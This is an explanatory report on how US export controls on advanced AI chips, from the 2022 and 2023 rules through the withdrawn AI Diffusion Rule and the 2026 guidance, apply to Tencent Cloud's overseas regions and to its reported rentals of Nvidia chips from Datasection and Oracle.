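# Tencent Cloud's overseas data centers and US export controls on AI chips

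## Tencent Cloud abroad and US chip rules before 2025

Tencent Cloud is the cloud computing business of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest video game publishers. It rents out servers, storage, databases and AI tools over the internet, in China and a growing number of other countries. The United States restricts who may obtain the most powerful chips for training and running AI models, most of which are designed by US companies such as Nvidia. By the end of 2024, three legal questions had different answers under US rules for a Chinese cloud provider with data centers abroad: whether it could own such chips outside China, whether it could rent them from another company, and whether the host country needed a license to receive them.

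### Tencent Cloud's business outside China

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Tencent Cloud Computing (Beijing) Company Limited*, Tencent Cloud sells more than 300 products in 13 categories, from computing and storage to security and AI. Most of this business does not depend on scarce chips. Game servers and payments databases, for example, run on general-purpose processors. Advanced AI chips matter when a customer, or Tencent itself, wants to train a large model or run one for many users at once.

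Tencent Cloud has two lines of business abroad, according to the research firm Forrester. The company serves Chinese firms as they expand overseas, including the carmaker NIO, the phone maker Honor and several game companies. It also works with local firms, such as Vector in Japan and the Southeast Asian internet companies Garena and GoTo. Its Southeast Asian business began with gaming, media and payments, where Tencent already had experience in China. Some banks and telecom operators in the region now use its face-recognition service to detect deepfakes when they verify customers' identities.

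Tencent also sells cloud software, Tencent Cloud Enterprise, that customers can run in their own buildings on hardware they choose. EqualOcean (2025) reports that in March 2024 Tencent used it to help Mobily, Saudi Arabia's second-largest telecom operator, build a cloud service for businesses. The customer can own the hardware in such deals, which matters under rules that depend on who receives a chip.

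Tencent Cloud is smaller than Alibaba Cloud, the largest Chinese provider, and far smaller than the US leaders, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. EqualOcean reports that Tencent Cloud's international business grew by double-digit percentages in each of the three years to the end of 2024.

Cloud companies describe where they operate in terms of regions and availability zones. A region is a place where the provider sells service, such as Frankfurt or Tokyo. An availability zone is one or more data centers within the region that can run independently of the others. Tencent Cloud's *Regions and Availability Zones*, a list the company updated in September 2024, defines a zone as a physical data center with its own power supply and network, so that a failure in one zone shouldn't stop the others. Customers usually pick the region closest to their users for speed and spread important systems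 over two zones. The number of regions or zones doesn't measure AI computing power, since a zone may hold only ordinary servers.

Tencent's September 2024 list has nine regions outside China, with 19 zones in total. Singapore had four zones, São Paulo had one, and Jakarta, Seoul, Tokyo, Bangkok, Frankfurt, Silicon Valley and Virginia had two each. Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, had three more. Tencent had no region in the Middle East. EqualOcean gives a total of 58 zones in "21 countries and regions" for the end of 2024, while Tencent's list has 48 zones worldwide. That list covers only virtual servers and probably omits zones reserved for banks and other special customers, which a later edition includes. The figure of 21 presumably counts cloud regions, since Tencent's list shows far fewer countries.

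### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations sort products into numbered categories. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the category, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. If a license is needed, BIS reviews the application with other agencies, often with an announced presumption that it will be approved or denied.

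The regulations cover more than shipments out of the United States. Sending a controlled product from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing it to a new user within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a US license, even if no American company takes part.

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs the H100, a data center chip launched in 2022, in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, using a process that PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* describes as tailored to Nvidia's needs. A server maker in Asia can then build the chip into a machine and ship it straight to Jakarta. US jurisdiction over that shipment depends on the technology used to design and make the chip. Under foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad falls under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified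 US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and manufacturing tools, so these rules can cover many chips made abroad. A foreign-made product also falls under US regulations if its US content exceeds a set share of its value. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the regulations do not apply to a foreign-made product outside the United States that meets neither test.

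BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable.

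For the H100, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk marks a figure that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros. TPP counts dense operations, without the shortcut, and the dense rate is half as high:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figures give the same TPP. The H100 performs 3,958 trillion operations with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without, and multiplying the second figure by 8 gives about 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for category 3A090.a, which covers the most tightly controlled data center chips. Even the slower plug-in card on PNY's data sheet, at 1,513 trillion 16-bit operations with sparsity, has a TPP of about 12,100.

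A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance per unit of area is high enough. BIS added this density test in 2023 to prevent buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips.

### From the destination to the headquarters

The first controls on these chips came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on October 7, 2022. The bureau (2022) justified them by citing the use of advanced computing in weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), the license requirement applied to chips going "to or within China". This made it a destination rule, which applied regardless of who received the chips.

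The rules left an obvious gap for companies like Tencent. A subsidiary in Singapore could buy H100s for a data center there without a license, as long as the chips stayed out of China and the buyer was not on a US blacklist. Engineers in Shenzhen could then use the chips over the network. A year later BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies, which it did not name, were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers abroad.

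The revised rule, in force since November 17, 2023, kept the controls on China and added two things. One was a license requirement based on the buyer's headquarters. It covers advanced AI chips destined for any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement applies regardless of where the chips will be located. BIS said that without it, Chinese companies could set up cloud servers in other countries and continue training AI models there. It gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located outside China, a description that fits Tencent Cloud. Tencent's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the requirement still applies because its headquarters is in Shenzhen.

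According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), this headquarters rule originally applied when the seller had "knowledge" of the recipient's status. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and a seller would almost certainly recognize Tencent. The requirement has remained in force through later changes to related rules, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

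BIS also extended the destination rule from China and Macau to all of Country Group D:5, as well as groups D:1 (listed for national security concerns) and D:4 (listed for missile proliferation concerns). It exempted countries that also appear on its lists of close partners. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are both in D:4. BIS was concerned that chips sold to a buyer in the Gulf or Central Asia might be diverted to China. It said it would generally presume approval of license applications for most buyers in these countries, but would presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

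Together, the two requirements meant that a Chinese company needed a license to take delivery of an H100 in any country outside the United States. None of the countries where Tencent Cloud had regions at the end of 2024 belonged to the newly covered groups, so in Frankfurt, Tokyo or Jakarta only the headquarters rule required it to get a license. In Saudi Arabia, the destination rule already applied to everyone.

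The 2023 rule was looser for a weaker tier of chips, category 3A090.b. BIS created an exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, that could let sellers ship these chips without a license, including to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese cloud provider could therefore still obtain some AI chips, but not the ones that mattered most for training large models.

### Why renting stayed outside the rules

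All of these requirements apply to the movement of goods. BIS had long held that providing computing power remotely was not an export of the hardware, because the customer receives no chip.

The position dates from an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009, issued after a company asked how the regulations applied to what were then called grid and cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that the regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

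The opinion had limits. Sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer would still be an export. A US person could not knowingly supply computing that directly assisted missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Conditions attached to the original sale of a computer could also restrict who could log in to it later, at least where the provider could tell which machine a customer was using.

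BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concluding that a program is not exported if a foreign customer uses it on a US server without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing the following month, counted this as the agency's third opinion on cloud services. Another, from 2011, concerned the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals.

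These opinions predate the chip controls by years. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that, as a result, Chinese users could move their computing to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response. It asked cloud companies for comments, including on whether they should have to verify their customers' identities, but took no further action then. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) takes that reply as BIS's acknowledgment that the chip rules did not cover cloud rental. This is the natural reading, because the requirements BIS wrote concerned deliveries, even though part of its stated purpose in 2023 was to stop Chinese companies from "accessing" data centers with advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing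 Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives the same description of the position before a new rule narrowed it in November 2026.

### What Tencent could do at the end of 2024

The table applies the rules to a few transactions in H100s.

| Transaction | October 2022 rule | From November 17, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent buys chips for Shanghai | License | License, denial presumed |
| Tencent buys chips for Frankfurt or Singapore | No license | License, under the headquarters rule |
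| Tencent buys chips for Saudi Arabia | No license | License, denial presumed |
| A Saudi company buys chips for Saudi Arabia | No license | License, approval generally presumed |
| A Japanese company buys chips for Japan | No license | No license |
| Tencent rents chips from the Japanese company | No license | No license |

US chip rules did not stop Tencent from opening data centers abroad. It could add zones wherever the host government allowed and fill them with ordinary servers. Outside the United States it could install advanced AI chips of its own only with a license. (A sale within the United States is not an export, so this requirement did not extend to its sites in Silicon Valley and Virginia.)

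Tencent could also rent the same chips from a company that had obtained them lawfully. This was simplest in a country like Japan, where a non-Chinese owner needed no license. In Saudi Arabia the owner did need one, and BIS could attach conditions on who used the machines. The legal position was less certain if a foreign company bought chips to host them for a single Chinese tenant. The headquarters rule covers chips "destined for" a Chinese-headquartered company, which arguably included these. By the reasoning of the cloud opinions, however, the tenant received computing power and the chips stayed with their owner.

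## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal, January 2025 to May 2026

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that would have required a license for advanced AI chips going to any country. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025. Companies had until May 15 to comply, and data center operators had until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards. BIS withdrew the rule on May 13, two days before the first deadline.

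The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed little about how Tencent buys chips, since the headquarters rule already required a license, but it would have placed new limits on renting them. Its withdrawal lifted those limits and also left some exporters unsure whether sales to Chinese companies abroad still needed a license.

### Three groups of countries

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan and Germany. A company based in one of these countries, with no parent company elsewhere, could receive chips there without applying for a license if it signed a certification about how it would use them.

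Most countries, including Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Singapore, fell into a middle group. BIS would presume approval of license applications for these countries until each reached a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. It would deny applications beyond the cap, but could double the cap for a country whose government gave the United States security assurances. Small orders were exempt, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year.

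The last group was China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, for which BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial. The same presumption applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries, so it would have covered Tencent's own purchases in both Tokyo and Jakarta. The table shows how the rule treated local companies without a Chinese parent.

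| Country | Group | Local buyer of H100s before the rule | Local buyer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Germany | Favored | No license | No license application, but a signed certification |
| Indonesia, Singapore | Middle | No license | License, approval presumed up to the cap |
| Saudi Arabia | Middle | License, approval generally presumed | License, approval presumed up to the cap |

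Large data center operators could avoid the country caps by applying for advance approval as a "validated end user". A universal approval, open to companies from the favored group of countries, covered data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. The holder could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US holders also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

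Each national approval covered one country and was open to companies from the middle group whose government had an arrangement with the US government. Its limit was to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s. Chips shipped under the approval did not count toward the country's cap.

Tencent could not realistically have qualified as an approved operator, because approved operators had to be free of Chinese ownership, control or influence. It could have been a customer of one, but not secretly, because operators with national approval had to give BIS a list of their customers every six months, and all approved operators had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies.

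### How the rule reached cloud rental

The Diffusion Rule did not change BIS's position that renting out computing power is not an export. It controlled the weights of a trained model, which the customer may take away. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

The rule put the weights of certain AI models in a new export category, 4E091. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the category covered models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, including any later training. It did not cover weights published for anyone to download. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than a closed model would need to match the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as published models improved. Exporting controlled weights to any destination required a license, and BIS would presume denial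 for companies based outside the favored group.

Suppose Tencent rented H100s from a Japanese company and used them to train a closed model above the threshold. The finished weights, on a server in Japan, would fall under US rules because the data center used US-controlled chips, even though no American had trained the model. Copying the weights to Shenzhen would require an export license, which BIS would probably refuse.

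BIS extended the risk to the Japanese company through a new "red flag", a warning sign that a business should resolve before proceeding. Helping to train such a model for a customer based outside the favored group created a "substantial risk" of an unlicensed export, for which the provider could share liability. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to do so. The National Law Review describes this as a presumption that effectively restricted cloud services for Chinese companies, although the red flag was strictly a duty to ask questions.

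The certification was stricter. A Japanese or German company that received chips without a license application had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside the favored group for training 4E091 models unless BIS agreed. Approved data center operators accepted the same condition. It would have applied to companies from the middle group, such as a Saudi developer, as well as to Tencent.

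The rule did not prohibit approved operators from renting out chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Training below 10^26 operations was also outside the new category, a high limit for a single rental customer. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach it. Tencent could therefore have served overseas users from rented chips and trained mid-sized models on them. It could also have trained larger models whose weights it intended to publish, though a cautious provider might have hesitated to rely on a promise of publication.

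The caps could also have affected Tencent indirectly. A data center owner in Indonesia or Singapore whose chip supply was capped would have had fewer chips to rent to Chinese customers or anyone else.

### The withdrawal and the arguments over it

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave two main reasons for the withdrawal: the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS also promised a replacement rule and a regulation to formalize the rescission. The regulation took until November 2026.

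Chipmakers had led the public campaign against the rule, and Nvidia had opposed it openly since January. The National Law Review reports that other AI infrastructure companies also lobbied against it. They had data center projects under way or planned in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India, where the rule would have limited how many chips they could install and how they could use them.

Friendly governments also objected to the rule, which put Israel, Iceland and 17 of the 27 European Union members in the middle group with no clear way to move up. The European Commission had expressed concern in January about the restrictions on some EU members. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also discussed the damage to allies and partners as a drawback of the rule.

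BIS justified the rule by citing US agencies' conclusion that advanced AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance. It also said the models could bring large economic and social benefits if vetted companies ran them securely, and the rule tried to let chips spread around the world on those terms. Harithas credited the rule with going beyond hardware to close gaps in cloud access and in protection against the theft of model weights.

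The rule's defenders had a good point about cloud access. The National Law Review concluded after the withdrawal that companies with lawfully obtained chips could once again rent them out for AI development in China. But this only weakly supports the country caps, since BIS could have limited chip rentals by Chinese customers without capping how many chips Poland or Singapore could buy.

The two sides also differed over what foreign data centers would do if US rules became too strict. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia want to sell to Chinese customers, and The National Law Review suggested that they might choose chips from the Chinese company Huawei if American chips came with a ban on such sales. On the day of the withdrawal, BIS tried to make that choice less attractive by issuing guidance that presumed Huawei's Ascend 910 series to be made in violation of US rules, so that a company using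 the chips anywhere could face penalties.

### The policy statement on training

BIS only partly returned to its old position on cloud services. In a policy statement also dated May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) updated its earlier advisory opinions and warned that training AI models for Chinese companies can require a license if someone in the transaction knows the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or weapons of mass destruction.

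The warning covers three situations:

- A seller ships advanced AI chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train such a model for a company based in China.
- A provider that already has the chips lets them be used for that training. BIS can treat this as an in-country transfer, a term that includes a change of use or user.
- A US person, which can mean an individual or a company, supports the training through a contract, a service or a job.

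The second situation departs furthest from the older cloud opinions because a change in what a machine does, or for whom, may require a license even if the machine is not moved.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the statement restricted. The *National Law Review* said that no US export control on cloud rental as such remained, and read the statement as a reminder of existing limits on certain users and uses. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argued that the statement could apply more broadly than the withdrawn controls. Both readings are defensible. The statement has no 10^26 threshold and no exemption for published models, so it can apply to a small or open model that the Diffusion Rule would not have covered. But it applies only if there is knowledge of a forbidden purpose, a condition the Diffusion Rule did not have.

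The statement would not require a license for ordinary commercial work by Tencent, such as training a model to run characters in a game. A general-purpose model is harder to judge because its developer may later supply it to many customers, including government agencies. BIS warned companies not to avoid finding out about such uses. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, Hughes Hubbard expected the agency to rely on the "high probability" part of the knowledge standard in future cases.

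BIS also threatened to add foreign companies that trained such models to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if they had broken no rule. This could deter a data center owner in Japan or Indonesia that depends on Nvidia for its next chip order more than a fine would.

### Tencent's listing by the Defense Department

The policy statement's test of a military-intelligence purpose is separate from the label "Chinese military company", which the US Defense Department has applied to Tencent since January 2025. Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law requires the department to publish a list of such companies. The January 2025 edition had 134 companies, according to Dawn's *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms*. Tencent denied being a military company. Palumbo's *Tencent Fights Against Its Designation as a Chinese Military Company*, published after Tencent's shares fell by around 10%,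 reported that the company said it would seek talks with the department and might sue.

Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* at the time called the 1260H list primarily a "name and shame" list, with some secondary effects. Defense laws passed before and after Tencent's listing attach further consequences, which WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) sets out. Since June 30, 2026, the Defense Department may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From June 30, 2027, it may not buy goods or services from other suppliers if they include those of listed companies, with an exception for components. It also may not contract with companies that use the same lobbyists as a listed company. The president must report to Congress on whether any listed company belongs on a separate Treasury list that bars Americans from trading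 the shares of companies on it.

The listing is not an export control and does not create a license requirement for chips or prohibit a Japanese or Saudi company from renting computing power to Tencent. Tencent is subject to a license requirement because it is headquartered in Shenzhen, and that requirement would apply even without the listing. A cautious cloud provider might still treat the listing as a reason to ask more questions about what Tencent is training.

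The department updated the list in June 2026, and Tribune's *United States adds popular Chinese firms to Pentagon's "Chinese military company" list* (2026) names Tencent among the companies on it. The update removed ten entities because they did not operate in the United States, but Tencent would have difficulty making that argument while it runs cloud regions in Virginia and Silicon Valley. A lawsuit may be more promising, since the department removed the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec in November 2026 to comply with a court order, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). Tencent appears to have still been on the list in early December.

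### Did the withdrawal suspend the headquarters rule?

The Diffusion Rule also removed the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the export regulations, which deals with particular users and uses and had contained the headquarters rule since November 2023. This change received little attention at first. BIS was creating a worldwide license requirement in section 742.6, so every buyer of those chips would need a license, and a separate rule for Chinese companies' foreign sites seemed unnecessary.

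After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, section 744.23 still named Chinese cloud providers abroad as an example, but only for the weaker chips in category 3A090.b. The license requirement for an H100 going to a Chinese company in Malaysia now rested on section 742.6, which applied to every destination and did not single out Chinese companies. A company's Chinese headquarters mattered only in the separate policy for reviewing license applications. If BIS was not enforcing that worldwide provision, an exporter could argue that no license requirement was left to enforce against such a sale to Tencent in Frankfurt or Jakarta.

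Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* gives a good answer to this argument, pointing out that the May 2025 announcement neither formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule nor changed any license requirement from before 2025. But Kessler's instruction was not to enforce the rule at all, and the press release did not explain what would happen to older requirements that the rule had moved.

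Doubt about the license requirement lasted about a year. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy advanced chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, without licenses. One unnamed source in the chip supply chain estimated that the number of chips was in the hundreds of thousands, but the estimate does not identify the buyers. Nvidia told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. If so, the uncertainty mattered more for other sellers, possibly including companies that build or resell servers with Nvidia chips.

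On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the headquarters rule had remained in force throughout. The bureau's policy of non-enforcement covered only the requirements that the Diffusion Rule had added, and the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated that rule. Sellers therefore still needed a license to send advanced AI chips to such companies anywhere outside the United States, unless one of a few exceptions applied. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace their customers' ownership, since an address does not show whether a buyer has a Chinese parent.

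The guidance allowed "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations to continue using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips already in place "until further notice". This mattered because US rules can prohibit almost any dealing with a product sold in violation of them, including running it. BIS did not define "bona fide" or say whether a Chinese company's subsidiary could qualify. It also did not forgive past sales. It pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

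According to Tolomia, former State Department official Chris McGuire argued that a related gap remained because chip factories such as TSMC no longer had to take extra care to check that the advanced chips they made were not going to Chinese shell companies. The guidance also did not change the rules on rental. A Chinese company could still use advanced AI chips owned by someone else, as long as the owner had obtained them lawfully and the policy statement's limits on military and weapons uses did not apply.

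## Tencent's new regions and rented Nvidia chips, February 2025 to November 2026

Tencent expanded abroad from early 2025. It announced or opened its own cloud sites in at least seven countries and reportedly rented advanced AI chips in other companies' data centers. Tencent publicized the sites, but most of what is known about the rentals comes from newspaper reports based on unnamed sources.

### Sites announced, opened and planned

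Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said at a company conference on October 29, 2026, that the business had 25 regions and 70 availability zones, including those in China. Tong said Tencent had added or expanded data centers in Frankfurt, Malaysia, Mexico, Osaka, Riyadh and Thailand over the previous year, according to *腾讯汤道生：腾讯云正加快全球数据中心建设* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网). That wording doesn't show which of them already serve customers.

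| Site | Announced | Latest public status | Announced investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, first Middle East region | February 2025 | Open, with one or two zones | Over $150 million |
| Jakarta, third data center | April 2025 | Part of Tencent's 2025 rollout | $500 million |
| Osaka, new region | April 2025 | In preparation in November 2025; on Tong's October 2026 list | No figure |
| Frankfurt, third zone | March 2026 | Due to open to customers in the second quarter of 2026; on Tong's list | No figure |
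| Johor, first Malaysian region | August 2026 | No opening date; Malaysia is on Tong's list | No figure |

Chen reported in Hong Kong's *The Standard* that Tencent would spend its Saudi investment "over the next few years" on infrastructure, resources and related initiatives. In September 2025 a Tencent director said the company was still building server rooms in Saudi Arabia and would launch the data center by the end of the year, according to Arab News' *Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services* (2025). Tong said Tencent was also seeking the approvals and certifications it needed to sell cloud services to Saudi government bodies and companies. Those approvals are separate from any US license for chips.

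Tong expected early demand from Chinese companies investing in Saudi Arabia and from the country's video game industry. MEA Tech Watch's *Tencent Cloud plans to boost Middle East data centre footprint* lists the first customers as Keeta, the international food delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, and several unnamed gaming companies.

Tencent's accounts of the Saudi region differ. In January 2026, press reports based on Tong's CNBC interview said it had one availability zone. In March, Tencent Cloud (2026) said it had launched two there in 2025. The second may have been finished but not yet in use, though Tencent has not explained the difference. Tong told CNBC that Tencent would add zones in the Middle East, Europe and Asia-Pacific over the next 12 to 18 months, or by about July 2027. *Tencent Expands Cloud Business in Middle East* (Clarke, 2026) reported that Tong would not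 name the countries that might host new Middle Eastern data centers.

The largest sum was $500 million for a third data center in Indonesia. Tencent vice president Li Qiang announced it in April 2025, according to EqualOcean's *Tencent Cloud Expands Global Footprint with New Data Centers* (2025). By November, Tencent Cloud (2025) listed a third Jakarta data center among the infrastructure it had rolled out that year. It also named the Indonesian internet company GoTo as a customer, but GoTo was using Tencent Cloud before the expansion. Tencent has not published how much of the $500 million it has spent.

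Grey's *Tencent Cloud launches Osaka Cloud Region and third data center in Japan* covered the launch announcement in April 2025, before Tencent had set up the Osaka data center. Tencent was still preparing the site seven months later. It is the company's third data center in Japan, after two in Tokyo. Tencent also planned to open a new office in Osaka.

The opening date of Tencent Cloud's third Frankfurt zone is also ambiguous. On March 2, 2026, the company announced "the opening" of the zone, but in the same press release it said customers could use it in the second quarter. Tencent named several European customers, including the German software company Maxon and the Turkish payments company iyzico, which processes transactions for more than 185,000 merchants. It did not say which of them would use the new zone.

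Malaysia is the newest region with a published plan. *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia* (Tanner, August 2026) reported that Tencent would build up to three zones in Johor, the state next to Singapore, but had given no launch date. *Tencent Cloud plans first Malaysian cloud region in Johor* (TechNode, 2026) describes the three zones as an initial phase, which suggests more could follow.

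Tencent's worldwide total rose from 56 zones in 21 regions in April 2025 to 64 zones in 22 regions that November, 66 in 23 in August 2026 and 70 in 25 in October 2026. The two regions added after August could be Malaysia and Mexico, since Tencent had no region in either country in 2024. The zone count is a less reliable measure of growth than the region count because Tencent may not count zones consistently. EqualOcean reported 58 zones for the end of 2024, two more than the company claimed the following April.

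### What is known about the chips in these sites

Tencent has not disclosed which chips it installed at any of the new sites. Its announcements give zones, investment sums and services. At the October conference Tong said the company had more than two million servers worldwide, but that figure includes general-purpose servers.

Tencent's announcements often mention AI, but much of what they describe would not need an H100. In Saudi Arabia, Tencent has promoted Palm AI, which recognizes people by their palms, and identity checks for banks. The Frankfurt release mentions an AI tool that makes 3D objects from text or pictures, alongside video streaming and payments. Running a finished model of this kind takes far less computing than training a large one, and less powerful chips can often do it. Tencent's Malaysian event also featured TokenHub, a service that gives businesses access to several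 large language models. Serving those models to many users can take a lot of computing, but the machines don't have to be in Malaysia.

Tong also said that overseas demand for Tencent Cloud's AI services had grown by a triple-digit percentage in a year (韦, 2026, *腾讯汤道生：过去一年，腾讯云海外AI需求实现三位数增长*, Beijing News). That means demand at least doubled, but Tencent did not say from what level.

Under the headquarters rule, Tencent would need a US license to install its own advanced AI chips at any of these sites, and opening a new availability zone is not evidence that it has such a license. The reports of Tencent using Nvidia's best chips abroad are about machines that other companies own.

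### Datasection

The first large rental to become public involved Datasection, a Tokyo company that buys AI chips and rents them out. In December 2025 the financial magazine *Barron's* reported that Tencent was a client of Datasection's data centers in Japan and Australia, which were to use chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. *Barron's* relied on one unnamed person, according to Asianet Newsable.

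The *Financial Times* reported more details within days. *China’s Tencent Gains Access to the “Banned” NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, by Zuhair, quotes the newspaper as reporting that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, at sites in Osaka and Sydney. Unnamed people told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Some later headlines attributed all 15,000 chips to Tencent, but the quoted report doesn't support that.

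The $1.2 billion comes to at least $80,000 per chip over the life of the contracts. That minimum assumes Tencent rented all 15,000 chips. If it rented fewer, the price per chip would be higher. Calculating an hourly rate would require knowing the length of the contracts.

Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm who the customer was. "I don't say yes; I don't say no," he told *Barron's*. Nvidia did not dispute that such rentals took place. Its spokesperson said the export rules were designed to let "approved firms" build and run clouds outside controlled countries. A Japanese company needed no US license to buy these chips for Japan, so "approved" may refer to Nvidia's own checks on its customers.

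Renting the chips was lawful because they stayed with their owner, provided that nobody involved knew of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose of the kind BIS had warned about in May 2025. *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also describes the arrangement as consistent with the rules, but calls it a loophole that worried US lawmakers. The legal position would have been less certain if Datasection had bought the chips specifically to host them for Tencent. Using an intermediary would not have settled that question, but it would have made it harder for a chip supplier to identify Tencent.

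An analyst at Bernstein Research told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies might prefer to keep renting even if they could buy more Nvidia chips at home. Zuhair points out that Blackwell chips considerably outperform the H200, an improved version of the H100 then expected to become available in China.

Datasection has kept growing. In June 2026 it announced a site near Bangkok with 4,696 B200 chips for a customer based in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. By July it was receiving servers with B300 chips, a later Blackwell model, and preparing a Japanese data center for operation, as described in Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*. It is unclear whether Tencent will use those servers. It is also unclear from either announcement whether the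 arrangement reported in December 2025 is still running.

### The Oracle lease

A much larger deal became public on October 1, 2026. The *Financial Times*, again citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Tencent had signed a five-year lease with the US company Oracle for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia. In *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, Dina (2026) puts the value at about $7 billion, with roughly 30% payable upfront, and describes the deal as Tencent's largest overseas lease from a US cloud provider.

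Five years contain 43,800 hours, so the implied price is:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 43,800 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, estimated that the price was 43% below the standard rate for renting an H100, which would make the standard rate about $2.80 an hour. The calculation assumes all the chips are available from the first day. If Oracle had brought them into service gradually, Tencent would have paid more for each hour it could use.

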